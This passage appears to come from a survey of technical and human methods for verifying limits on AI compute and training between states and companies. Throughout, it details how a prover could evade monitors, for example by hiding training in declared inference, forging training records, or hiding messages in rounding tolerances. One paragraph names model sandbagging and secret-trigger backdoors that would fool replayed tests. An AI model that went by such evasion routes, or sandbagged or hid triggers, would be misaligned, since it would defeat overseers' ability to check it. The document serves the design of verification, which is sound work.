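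Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The project will record measurements of network traffic but not its contents, so it is closer to a bandwidth monitor than to Cankaya's tap. One goal is to detect traffic above an agreed limit. The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan, and will publish the failures as well as the successes. Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that making sure taps are correctly installed is one of the hardest parts. It also reports that Amodo's review of the field rates that work as "not on track".

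*Fides* is a software simulation of a hashing tap, written to test ideas from Plan A. In its demonstration, a device hides a training step in work it declares as serving. Random checks have about a 46% chance of catching the device in any one period, and a more than 99.7% chance over ten periods. The simulation uses real cryptography but invented chip activity, so the result supports the sampling arithmetic but does not test how a physical tap would perform.

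## Accounting for all the work a known data center did

A verifier may have confirmed every job a prover declared and still not know whether the same chips did anything else. To find out, it can check whether the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*, and it is their main way of meeting subgoal 2.A with equipment outside the chip. It works like a balance sheet:

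number of chips × time − idle time = time spent on declared workloads

If the right side is smaller than the left, the chips may have used the difference for undeclared work. The two sides will never match exactly, so the verifier needs the gap to be smaller than the amount of work a violation would take.

Baker and colleagues also compared chips with five other resources that a verifier might try to account for, including water and skilled staff. Only chips are both fairly specific to large-scale AI and physically large.

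The hypothetical state from the start of this comparison openly trains a translation model on 10,000 H100s and secretly trains a forbidden one on the same chips. Over 90 days the cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours. If the chips are idle 5% of the time, the state has to explain the other 20.5 million, including those it spent on the forbidden model.

### How long the declared work should have taken

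Counting the hours when chips are active is relatively easy. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. They could read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with their own devices. The owner could examine a random sample of meters for unauthorized functions.

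It is much harder to say how many hours a declared job should have used, because a chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%. One way around this is to assume that the prover ran its work efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose training the translation model took 1.5×10^25 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% utilization, training used 10.4 million chip-hours, which leaves about 10 million unexplained, enough to train a second model of nearly the same size. If they ran at 20%, as the state claims, training used 20.8 million chip-hours, which accounts for the full total.

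The verifier therefore wants to assume a high utilization, but then it will accuse honest provers whose engineers are less skilled. Baker and colleagues would base the figure on what other developers have achieved with similar jobs and clusters. The verifier could also help a struggling prover reach that figure. This would give technology to a rival, but the rival's gains would be limited because many developers already reach about 50% utilization in training.

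An assumption that is too low, by contrast, lets the state hide work. If the verifier assumes 40% and the state secretly reaches 50%, the state finishes the translation model with two million chip-hours to spare. At 50%, those chip-hours are enough for almost 4×10^24 FLOP of hidden work.

### Estimating operations from power

The verifier could instead measure how much electricity the chips use and multiply it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. This avoids guessing how fast the prover worked, but the second number is hard to determine because it depends on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and how often the chip has to fetch data from memory. The weather can also matter. Meta noticed that its speed while training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

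A power reading may therefore fit several explanations. For example, the chip may have done one number of operations if it was training a model, or a different number if it was serving users. Baker and colleagues would have the prover show the results of the work that one of these explanations describes.

Recomputation causes another mismatch. During training, chips often calculate an intermediate result twice because that is quicker than storing and fetching it. The meter counts both calculations, but the size of the declared model implies only one. The verifier could cap the ratio of metered to implied operations, but banning recomputation altogether would make training considerably less efficient. The method suits inference better because finished models don't normally need to recompute anything. A prover might also try to declare the same work twice, which Baker and colleagues leave to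 the checks on the declared work itself.

Where the meters go affects the error. A few standard meters can measure a whole data center, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip separately avoids this subtraction but may mean redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors.

### Recognizing work by its electrical signature

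Baker and colleagues' remaining option is to check whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared job. The verifier would count a chip-hour as explained only if its pattern matched. This check could also expose a prover that had found a faster method, because the new method might produce a different pattern.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this on one Nvidia H200. A probe around the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted activity (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). The model flagged any current that looked different, so the verifier didn't need examples of hidden training to build it.

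The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

These are strong results for a small test. The model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. Kimpson also left out a disguise that had greatly reduced detection in earlier studies, which used detectors trained on examples of forbidden work. A real data center would run many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of every kind of declared work.

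Those recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson left a declared activity out of them, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so the verifier would notice the mistake. But when training got into the recordings, the monitor could fail to flag hidden training. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag.

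An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, not whether it was training or how much work it did, so signatures can't replace an estimate of total computation. Signatures also work best alongside re-execution. Kimpson cites earlier work with Baker and Graham in which power readings set a much tighter limit on hidden compute once the verifier could re-run the declared jobs.

### Work that isn't AI

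The account must also cover the hours that AI chips spend on other work, such as climate modeling. The prover could move such work to other kinds of processor, or do the same task with a neural network so that the usual checks apply. If neither is practical, Baker and colleagues suggest developing a special check for that type of work, or classifying it from its code, its data movements or the layout of the cluster. If the work isn't sensitive, the prover could let the verifier inspect it directly.

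All of this takes effort for each type of program, so it might be better for a treaty to keep non-AI work out of the largest AI data centers.

### Disclosures by AI companies

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, proposed a form of compute accounting for companies in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Developers would regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the compute they can see was used as claimed and that the company has no other compute. The purpose is "pacing", or deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI.

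Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work:

1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and who started it. Depending on the job, the log also covers the code, the data, the model and whether the output will feed into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.
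3. People and AI systems sort the jobs by purpose. Anything that helps make AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
4. The company estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.
5. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with known errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something other than capabilities research.
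6. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Their example shows a company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

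In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. Governments would use that year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could use compute that the log doesn't cover or describe capabilities research as something else, sometimes without its leadership knowing. They estimate that further measures could let auditors hold the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail, so the 6% is better read as a target for auditors than as a measured error rate.

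### From companies to states

The scheme relies on a government with authority over the company. Dean and Larsen want companies to make disclosures through channels where false reports carry penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later including financial filings. No court has comparable authority over a major power, so if one reported falsely, another state could only retaliate or leave the agreement.

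A state could also order its companies to falsify their logs. Cankaya assumes the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies. The verifier would then need evidence that doesn't come from the companies' own software, such as power meters, network taps and re-execution. Foreign auditors probably couldn't read code or customers' conversations, so they would have to rely on a machine that both sides trust.

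The account would have to start from data centers instead of companies. Some developers rent most of their compute, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Under an agreement between states, the account must count each chip-hour exactly once. Company accounts could count a rented chip-hour twice or miss it, and they might leave out military users.

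*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may be best to begin with domestic rules and then extend them to other countries. Companies could test the logging and sorting in the meantime. But the 6% estimate was made for companies, and a hostile state has far more ways to cheat, so basing a treaty on that number would be risky.

### What a 6% error leaves room for

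Even if auditors achieved 6% between states, how useful that was would depend on the limit. At the working rate of 4×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, 100,000 H100s can do about 3×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 6% of that is about 1.8×10^25 FLOP.

This is 18 times the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and nearly twice the limit of 10^25 that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. A state could therefore break either limit without exceeding the margin of error. To rule that out at this one cluster, auditors would have to reduce the error to about 0.3% for the MIRI treaty's limit and 3% for the 10^25 limit. Under a limit of 10^27, the unexplained work would be less than 2% of what a violation requires.

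The margin grows with the number of chips and the length of time. For a state with a million H100s, an unexplained 6% over a year is about 7.6×10^26 FLOP, which is more than Grok 4's training run used and three-quarters of 10^27. The state might not be able to use it all for one model, since the unexplained hours could be scattered over many sites and bandwidth limits would make them harder to combine. Verifying a low limit would still require a second kind of evidence to show that those hours didn't go into training.

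The same error matters much less under a cap on shares. If a company reports that 15% of its compute goes to capabilities research and the auditor undercounts by six percentage points, the true figure is 21%. That is well over the cap but far below the 66% in the example without pacing, so most of the slowdown would remain.

### Totals or evidence on each workload

Cankaya wants evidence about every forward pass because totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the split between training and inference, don't show which models a developer ran or what it used them for. With that evidence, a verifier could in principle check almost any rule, including rules that countries adopt later.

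Lifland considers verified compute totals necessary even for rules that don't mention compute, because unmonitored compute can be used to break almost any restriction short of switching the chips off. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) argues that, under a pause on training, re-running samples can show that the declared work was permitted inference, but the verifier also has to account for undeclared computation.

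These positions conflict less than they seem to. Cankaya's design includes resource accounting as a defense against hidden work, and Dean and Larsen's totals come from a log with an entry for every job. They differ on how much of the underlying evidence a verifier must be able to check, which depends on the rule being verified.

| Rule | What totals can do | Evidence needed on each workload |
|---|---|---|
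| Cap on a state's total compute use | Verify it | None |
| Cap on the share used for capabilities research | Verify it, once the jobs are sorted correctly | A sample, to check the sorting |
| Limit on the FLOP in one training run | Rule out hidden runs larger than the margin of error | Proof of which jobs belong to which model |
| Ban on all new training | Limit the room for hidden training | Proof that declared inference is genuine |
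| Only approved models may run | Show whether unexplained work remains | The identity of the model in each sampled job |
| Ban on certain uses of approved models | Show whether unexplained work remains | The model's inputs and outputs |

The AI Futures Project's own proposals don't all fit in the upper rows. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, they include minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and limits on which model a company may use for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by Lifland and Dean (as elifland and romeo, 2026), compares a compute cap with a rule that researchers may only use models that are several months old. Lifland and Dean slightly prefer the cap but would ideally have both. To check compliance with the rule on model age, the verifier must know which model ran in each research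 job, and this could differ between two companies with identical totals.

Cankaya is right about rules on particular models and uses, but states may not start with those. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what a verifier could check now or soon. For a cap on shares of compute or a very high training limit, totals would give useful evidence sooner and expose fewer secrets. Totals would be less useful for a limit near 10^24 FLOP, because a large data center could break it with a fraction of a percent of its time.

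## Checking a declared workload and its model without exposing them

Adding up chip-hours only works if the declared jobs are real, so a verifier also has to check the jobs themselves. The designs do this in much the same way:

1. While a job runs, the prover commits to a record of it by giving the verifier hashes of the data. In some designs, network taps or the chips produce the hashes.
2. The verifier later picks a random part of the record.
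3. The prover puts the data for that part into a protected computer, which confirms that the data match the hashes.
4. The computer runs that part of the job again and compares the result with the record. Researchers call this step *re-execution*.
5. The computer releases only an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand.

The prover commits before it knows which part the verifier will pick, so it can't keep an honest record of only that part. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chip inspections. A match supports subgoal 1.A, that the prover did the work it declared. For subgoal 1.B, the same computer can then run the verifier's tests on the data.

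### Re-running parts of a training run

For training, Baker and colleagues suggest *proof-of-learning*. It uses the kind of training record that Shavit's protocol requires, with full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier takes one saved copy, trains it on the next stretch of data and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Each stretch must begin exactly where the last one ended, so the prover can't stitch unrelated runs together.

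Repeating parts of a training run to check them can take a lot of computing. Suppose the hypothetical state trains its translation model on 10,000 H100s and saves a copy every ten minutes. A checking cluster of 100 H100s would need about 17 hours to repeat one ten-minute stretch. Repeating 300 stretches, enough for a 95% chance of catching a record that is 1% false, would take about seven months. The state could shorten the stretches by saving copies more often, which takes more storage, or the two sides could build a larger cluster. Catching a record that is mostly false would take far fewer samples.

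A forger may be able to pass proof-of-learning without doing the training. The check usually allows small differences between the recorded and recomputed results, so a forger can try to construct saved copies of the model and data that keep each short stretch within the allowance. Shavit left this problem of false training records open, and Baker and colleagues still list detecting such specially designed code and data as unsolved. A match on a few stretches is therefore not yet strong evidence that a state's training record is genuine.

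Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, whose work Harack and colleagues cite, developed a check that relies on memorization and takes less computation. Models tend to do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so the verifier can test whether each saved copy of the model does so on the data it was supposedly just trained on. This can show that the developer never used some of the declared data. It is less useful for finding data that the developer left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test.

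### Why a second run gives different numbers

Even an honest prover may fail a simple comparison of results, because computers round after each addition. A machine that keeps only three digits would round 100 plus 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would change nothing. If it added 0.4 and 0.4 first, it would get 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among many small circuits, which can change the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the result.

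The order often depends on how many requests the chip is handling together, called the *batch size*. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests on models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeating a run gave identical results, but changing the batch size shifted the numbers by up to about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. Even differences this small change a hash completely, and they can occasionally lead a language model to choose a different word, after which the rest of its answer may differ too.

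Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether the differences are really random. For the most part they aren't. On Nvidia chips running common, unmodified software, repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used to serve the model
- the way the developer had divided the model among chips
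- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Two chips of the same type also gave identical results. The exception was some software for models compressed into whole-number formats. This software adds the parts of a sum in whatever order they finish, and that order varies from run to run.

### Exact replay or a tolerance band

One remedy is to record those five facts and reproduce the calculation exactly. Four of them rarely change while a model is in service, and the fifth, the batch size, adds one number to the record for each step. The prover can store a hash of one value from late in the calculation instead of every intermediate result, because that value depends on everything before it.

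The verifier can use a different type of chip from the one that ran the workload. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the real chip's. With such a program, each of two rivals could check the other's Nvidia chips on processors it made itself.

Ordinary processors are slow, but the verifier only needs to check a sample. Cankaya's example is a daily check of 3,200 requests, each about 6,000 tokens long, to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would keep about three server processors busy, and imitating a GPU would raise that to at least 30. If one record in a thousand were false, the check would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

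That figure assumes the false records are scattered. The 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches, so if a cheater falsified whole batches, the chance of detection would drop to about 5%. The verifier could avoid this by taking each request from a different batch. In Cankaya's tests, a result depended on the number of other requests in its batch but never on their contents. But *Signed but Steerable* describes a compressed 8-bit format in which the contents of the other requests changed a result by up to 0.03, so the prover would have to record whole batches for software like that.

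Another remedy is software that always adds in the same order, whatever the batch size. An early version reduced a system's speed by about 20%, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown with its own. Fixing the order makes replay simpler but removes a possible sign of cheating. With ordinary software, a prover that declares 32 requests and secretly runs 33 may get slightly different numbers, which would reveal the extra request. This sign is unreliable, however, because Cankaya sometimes got identical results from neighboring batch sizes, and once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the stage in which the model reads them.

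The third remedy is to accept small differences, and *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test for doing so. The verifier runs the claimed model on the recorded question and answer, then measures how far the answer departs from what the model should have produced. The verifier then checks whether ordinary rounding could explain the gap, or whether the provider used a different model, a coarser number format or other settings. The test needs the provider's random seed because a language model's output is partly random.

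A tolerance band is probably enough for a rule that companies must serve the model they advertise. It is weaker against a state that wants to hide things, because the state can encode secret messages in the permitted differences. Statistical checks can limit how much information gets through but can't reduce it to zero. Exact replay would close that channel, but so far Cankaya has shown it only for inference on Nvidia chips. Training has an additional step that works backward through the model, and some common software for that step adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer predictable alternatives because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

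### Where the check takes place

Harack and colleagues call their goal *verifiable confidential computing*. Nobody else could see what a prover computed, but the prover could later prove exactly what it computed and that it computed nothing else. No existing system achieves this, but they describe two ways to come close.

One approach uses confidential computing on the prover's own AI chips to produce commitments to the code and the data. States could start using it soon if they trusted the chips. The other uses simple devices in the data center's network to make the commitments, so it also works with chips that lack confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think the underlying technology is mature, but they don't know how hard, slow or expensive it would be to install at scale. States could also use both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

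In either case the prover sends the encrypted data to a *mutually verified data center*. Both sides inspect the building and its machines and watch them continuously, and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The machines check the data against the commitments, run the verifier's secret tests, release the result and delete the data. Harack and colleagues favor a site in a neutral country and suggest building several, so that no host could gain leverage by threatening to shut one down. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone attacked the site.

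They think construction could start immediately, but no publicly known security measures would reliably protect such a site from the most capable states. They consider its feasibility a major open question for the whole field.

Some results may be too unclear for a program to judge. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could then look at the data inside the building and send out a single yes or no for each judgment. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, the strictest version would have them live in isolation for years afterward, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

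The check could also happen before the prover can use its own work. In one scheme, the prover's data center encrypts a newly trained model with two keys, one held by each side. The model goes to the neutral site for testing, and the verifier hands over its key only when the tests are finished. This gives the prover a strong reason to resolve questions quickly, but it also lets the verifier delay a rival's most valuable model.

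Baker and colleagues propose re-running the samples on the same small shared clusters that analyze the recordings. A small cluster is easier to inspect, but it can check only a little of a very large run, as the training example shows.

Cankaya's system overview would keep the data in the prover's building, and not even encrypted copies would leave. This is a change from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), in which the prover would send the data to a privacy-preserving verification facility. Keeping the data on site should make the system easier for a prover to accept. But every monitored data center would then need its own checking room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared facilities would be better.

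### One request through Cankaya's audit

Suppose a user in the prover's country asks a chatbot a question. The network taps have already recorded the question and the answer as part of a stream of other data, and both sides have the hashes. Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick the hashes that cover this exchange. In Cankaya's design, the audit then goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes into the checking room over a one-way link.
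2. The prover supplies the recorded traffic, its description of what the traffic contains, and the details needed for exact replay.
3. At least three computers receive identical copies. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each confirms that the data match the hashes and pieces the question and answer back together.
4. Each computer has the answer generated again. It can pass the heavy arithmetic to a fast AI chip that nobody trusts, as long as it gives that chip only the question. The chip can't simply copy the recorded answer because it never receives it.
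5. Screening software checks whether the job was inference, whether the model is on the approved list and whether the use is permitted.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both sides. Normally it contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If there is a violation, it can also point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The audit can fail in three ways. If the prover can't supply data that match the hashes, it fails the audit outright. If the data match but the replay produces a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the prover may have run another job or given false details, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree with each other, no result leaves the room, and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

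A malicious computer could leak a secret by causing disagreements on purpose. Each disagreement carries only one bit to the outside world, but many together could encode the secret. Cankaya would therefore have the parties agree on a maximum rate of faults. They would also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was an accident. If a cheater could always blame a broken machine, the audit would deter very little, but treating every fault as cheating could destroy the agreement. Cankaya's draft doesn't yet describe what an investigation would involve.

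Harack and colleagues point out a further problem with systems that use the internet. A replay can feed the model the same web pages it received the first time, but the verifier can't tell what an outside server did with the messages the model sent it. That server might have been helping the prover cheat. Since many AI systems now browse the web and operate other software, this problem could affect a large share of ordinary work.

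### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cankaya's backup plan would replace the trusted computers with *zero-knowledge proofs*, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A prover could show that it knows weights that match a certain fingerprint and turn a given input into a given output, without showing the weights to anyone.

Generating the proofs takes far longer than running the model. Cankaya cites the zkLLM system, which needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes less than a second on an A100. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the method was impractical at scale.

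Random sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. About 30 A100s could produce 3,200 such proofs a day, so a state with hundreds of thousands of chips could spare enough for the task. Frontier models are much larger and often process longer texts, which would increase the computation per proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that a model's weights stay the same between requests, which could let a prover reuse part of the work and reduce the computation per proof.

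A more basic obstacle is that these proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. A proof can therefore show that a whole-number version of the model gives about the same answer as the chip, but matching the chip exactly would require reproducing all its rounding inside the proof, which nobody has yet done efficiently. Most of these systems also reveal the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which a developer may want to keep secret.

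Zero-knowledge proofs are even harder to apply to training than to inference. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a way to extend them to frontier training runs. They think the proofs would have to slow training by less than 10% to be worth using. Earlier systems, which handled only inference and light adjustments to a model, are far from meeting that limit. For now, zero-knowledge proofs look most useful for checking small samples of inference.

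### Proving which model ran

All these checks need a way to identify the model, usually a hash of its weights. The verifier can store this hash without learning anything useful about the model.

Harack and colleagues suggest keeping the fingerprints in a *registry*. An entry could record who made the model, the tests run on it and their results, and the compute used to make it and any earlier models it was built from. Cankaya's rule against using unapproved models would apply even inside the company that made them. Approval would also cover the surrounding software, or *scaffolding*, that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. Deciding which models to approve takes judgment, even though checking a fingerprint against the approved list is simple.

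The verifier needs the same hash of the model's weights at each stage to confirm that a state is using the model it had tested. The protected computer hashes the weights before it runs the safety test and attaches the hash to the result. The registry stores both. When the verifier later samples answers from the public service, it has them replayed with the weights that match that hash. If the state has switched models, the replayed answers will usually differ from the sampled ones.

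Developers often compress a model into a coarser number format before releasing it. The compressed model has a different fingerprint and may behave slightly differently, so inspectors should test the version that people will use. Otherwise, they would have to confirm that the compressed version came from the tested one.

Workload certificates like those in Baker and colleagues' on-chip layer could attach the fingerprint to every answer without a replay. *KNOX* (2026) describes a signed record that ties together the weights, the input and the output, so that nobody can substitute another model undetected. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights only once, at startup, which limits the overhead. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no vendor yet offers such a certificate for complete answers, though Anthropic and Google sign parts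 of their models' intermediate reasoning.

Such certificates rely on secret keys inside the chips, so Harack and colleagues suggest a check that depends less on those keys. The verifier would send a chip a small calculation that it can finish within about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model is already in its memory. Loading the model from elsewhere would take seconds. Sending the challenge to all the declared chips at once would prevent one chip from doing the calculation for another. Nobody has designed a suitable calculation yet. Harack and colleagues also suggest that chips could keep a log of every model they load, but that would again rely on the chips' security.

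Knowing which model someone tested doesn't show that it behaved normally in the test. A model might deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer might also train it to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase. In either case, replaying the test would reproduce the same harmless answers and show a match. One partial defense is to keep the records and re-examine them later with better software, so that a cheater would have to fool future tests as well as current ones.

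### Allowing only a frozen model and small inputs

A replay can also succeed when the program is a training program in disguise, because it shows only that the program produced a certain output. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a way to rule this out without showing the verifier any confidential information.

The prover commits to a model's weights and the code that runs it, then freezes both. From then on, the prover must be able to reproduce any output using the frozen weights and code, a small amount of input and a small amount of computation. The paper calls such work *compartmentalized*. It argues that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training can't be.

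Even a very long request of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes, while reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens would require about 2 terabytes of input, a million times as much. The prover could try to divide the training into steps of a million tokens each, but every step needs the weights from the step before, and those aren't in the frozen package. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and the other numbers kept during training come to about 10 terabytes, five million times the size of the request. Compression would reduce this, but probably not by enough. According to the paper, even a training method designed to evade the check would fail.

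Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because much of it is ordinary inference. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses 95% of its compute, which is monitored, to run a model on tasks and score its attempts. The developer does the rest of the training on the other 5%, which it hides. Each attempt on the monitored chips could be a small, reproducible job with an approved model, so it would pass the check.

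Freezing the model would still hinder reinforcement learning, which works best when the attempts come from the latest version of the model. The developer would have to commit to each new version before the monitored chips could run it. Allowing a new version every hour would hardly slow the developer down, but allowing one only every few months would make the attempts increasingly out of date, though they might still be useful for training. Ansari warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers do more at the inference stage. States that use this check would therefore also have to limit how often developers can deploy new models, and search for hidden chips that do the rest of the training.

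## Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services

A verifier can re-run only the work that the prover declares. Most of the designs therefore also include some mix of inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services to learn about anything the prover does not declare.

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods. Some are *national technical means*, the arms control term for what a state can do without its rival's help. Others need access to sites or changes to chips. The table shows how a state might evade each one.

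| Group | Method | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite and aerial images | Build underground and hide the cooling |
| | Whistleblowers | Keep the project small and secret |
| | Energy monitoring | Mask the power use |
| | Customs data | Make chips at home or use old ones |
| | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data center inspections | Hide hardware or doctor the logs |
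| | Chip factory inspections | Hide production capacity |
| | AI developer inspections | Hide code, or use an organization not registered as an AI developer |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Alter the chip or fake its location |
| | Chips that report forbidden use | Alter the firmware or spread the training out |

Whistleblowers don't fit neatly into the first group. An employee may manage to contact a foreign government in secret, but a determined state can try to block such contact. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular staff interviews as a remedy, but the state would have to agree to them.

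### What inspectors could conclude

In a data center, inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared list, add up the chips' speeds to see whether the site exceeds its limit, and look for tampering. They could also check the chips' activity logs, if the chips keep them, to see whether only licensed code ran. Baker and colleagues add an IAEA practice, visiting a site during construction to check that the building has no hidden rooms.

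Inspectors at a chip factory could estimate its maximum output from its floor space and number of lithography machines. They could also take chips off the production line to check for any security features the agreement requires.

At an AI developer, inspectors would read code, check that the company runs its safety tests properly and interview key staff. This kind of inspection gives the weakest evidence, because a developer can change or hide software much faster than a data center operator can hide hardware.

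Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so the MIRI treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows *challenge inspections*, short-notice visits to a suspected site. The host state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials could watch it and search people and vehicles as they left. That would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, but not hard to erase their data.

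Each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If intelligence services had a list of 200 equally suspicious buildings and one of them held a secret cluster, 20 visits would have a 10% chance of finding it. Challenge inspections are therefore mainly useful for confirming a good tip.

The rule for approving inspections is a bigger weakness. Each inspection needs consensus in the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although nobody has used the procedure. A state that blocked an inspection would still risk a verifier treating the refusal as a sign of guilt.

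### Whistleblower programs

Baker and colleagues' three human layers of verification are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. These layers rely mainly on how hard it is for a large group of people to keep a secret.

A whistleblower first needs a way to reach the verifier. Encrypted internet services offer little protection to someone whose government has a camera in the room or has compromised the computer. Baker and colleagues instead propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so their length wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

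Employees may also take part in a violation without realizing it. A technician who installs 5,000 chips in a warehouse may not know that the state left the warehouse out of its declaration. During the visit, employees could therefore use a supervised computer to read the declarations about their own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. This keeps the declarations secret from the verifier and makes it harder for the employer to intimidate the employee.

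The state might send actors in place of its real engineers. To detect this, the verifier could look up the visitors' publications and ask them technical questions. Each actor would also be one more person who could report the deception. It would be impractical for every employee to visit, since TSMC alone has around 100,000.

Rewards are another way to encourage reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A treaty violation might produce no fine to share, so governments would need another source of money. Scher and colleagues warn that a state may see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray it. Their treaty treats retaliation as a violation in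 itself and offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, though asylum is of little use to someone who can't leave the country.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines the cases of 30 whistleblowers. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and at least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Most suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. The retaliation happened mostly in the United States, where whistleblowers have some legal protection, and an authoritarian government could do much worse.

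Timing is also a problem for a treaty, because a forbidden training run might take three months, while the median duration was about three years in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date. Because the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, it can't be used to estimate how often people who know about a violation stay silent, which is what a verifier would most need to know.

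### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews with employees can expose a violation even if the employees don't want to reveal it, since their false stories may not match. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology. Scher lists research into lie detection as an option but notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

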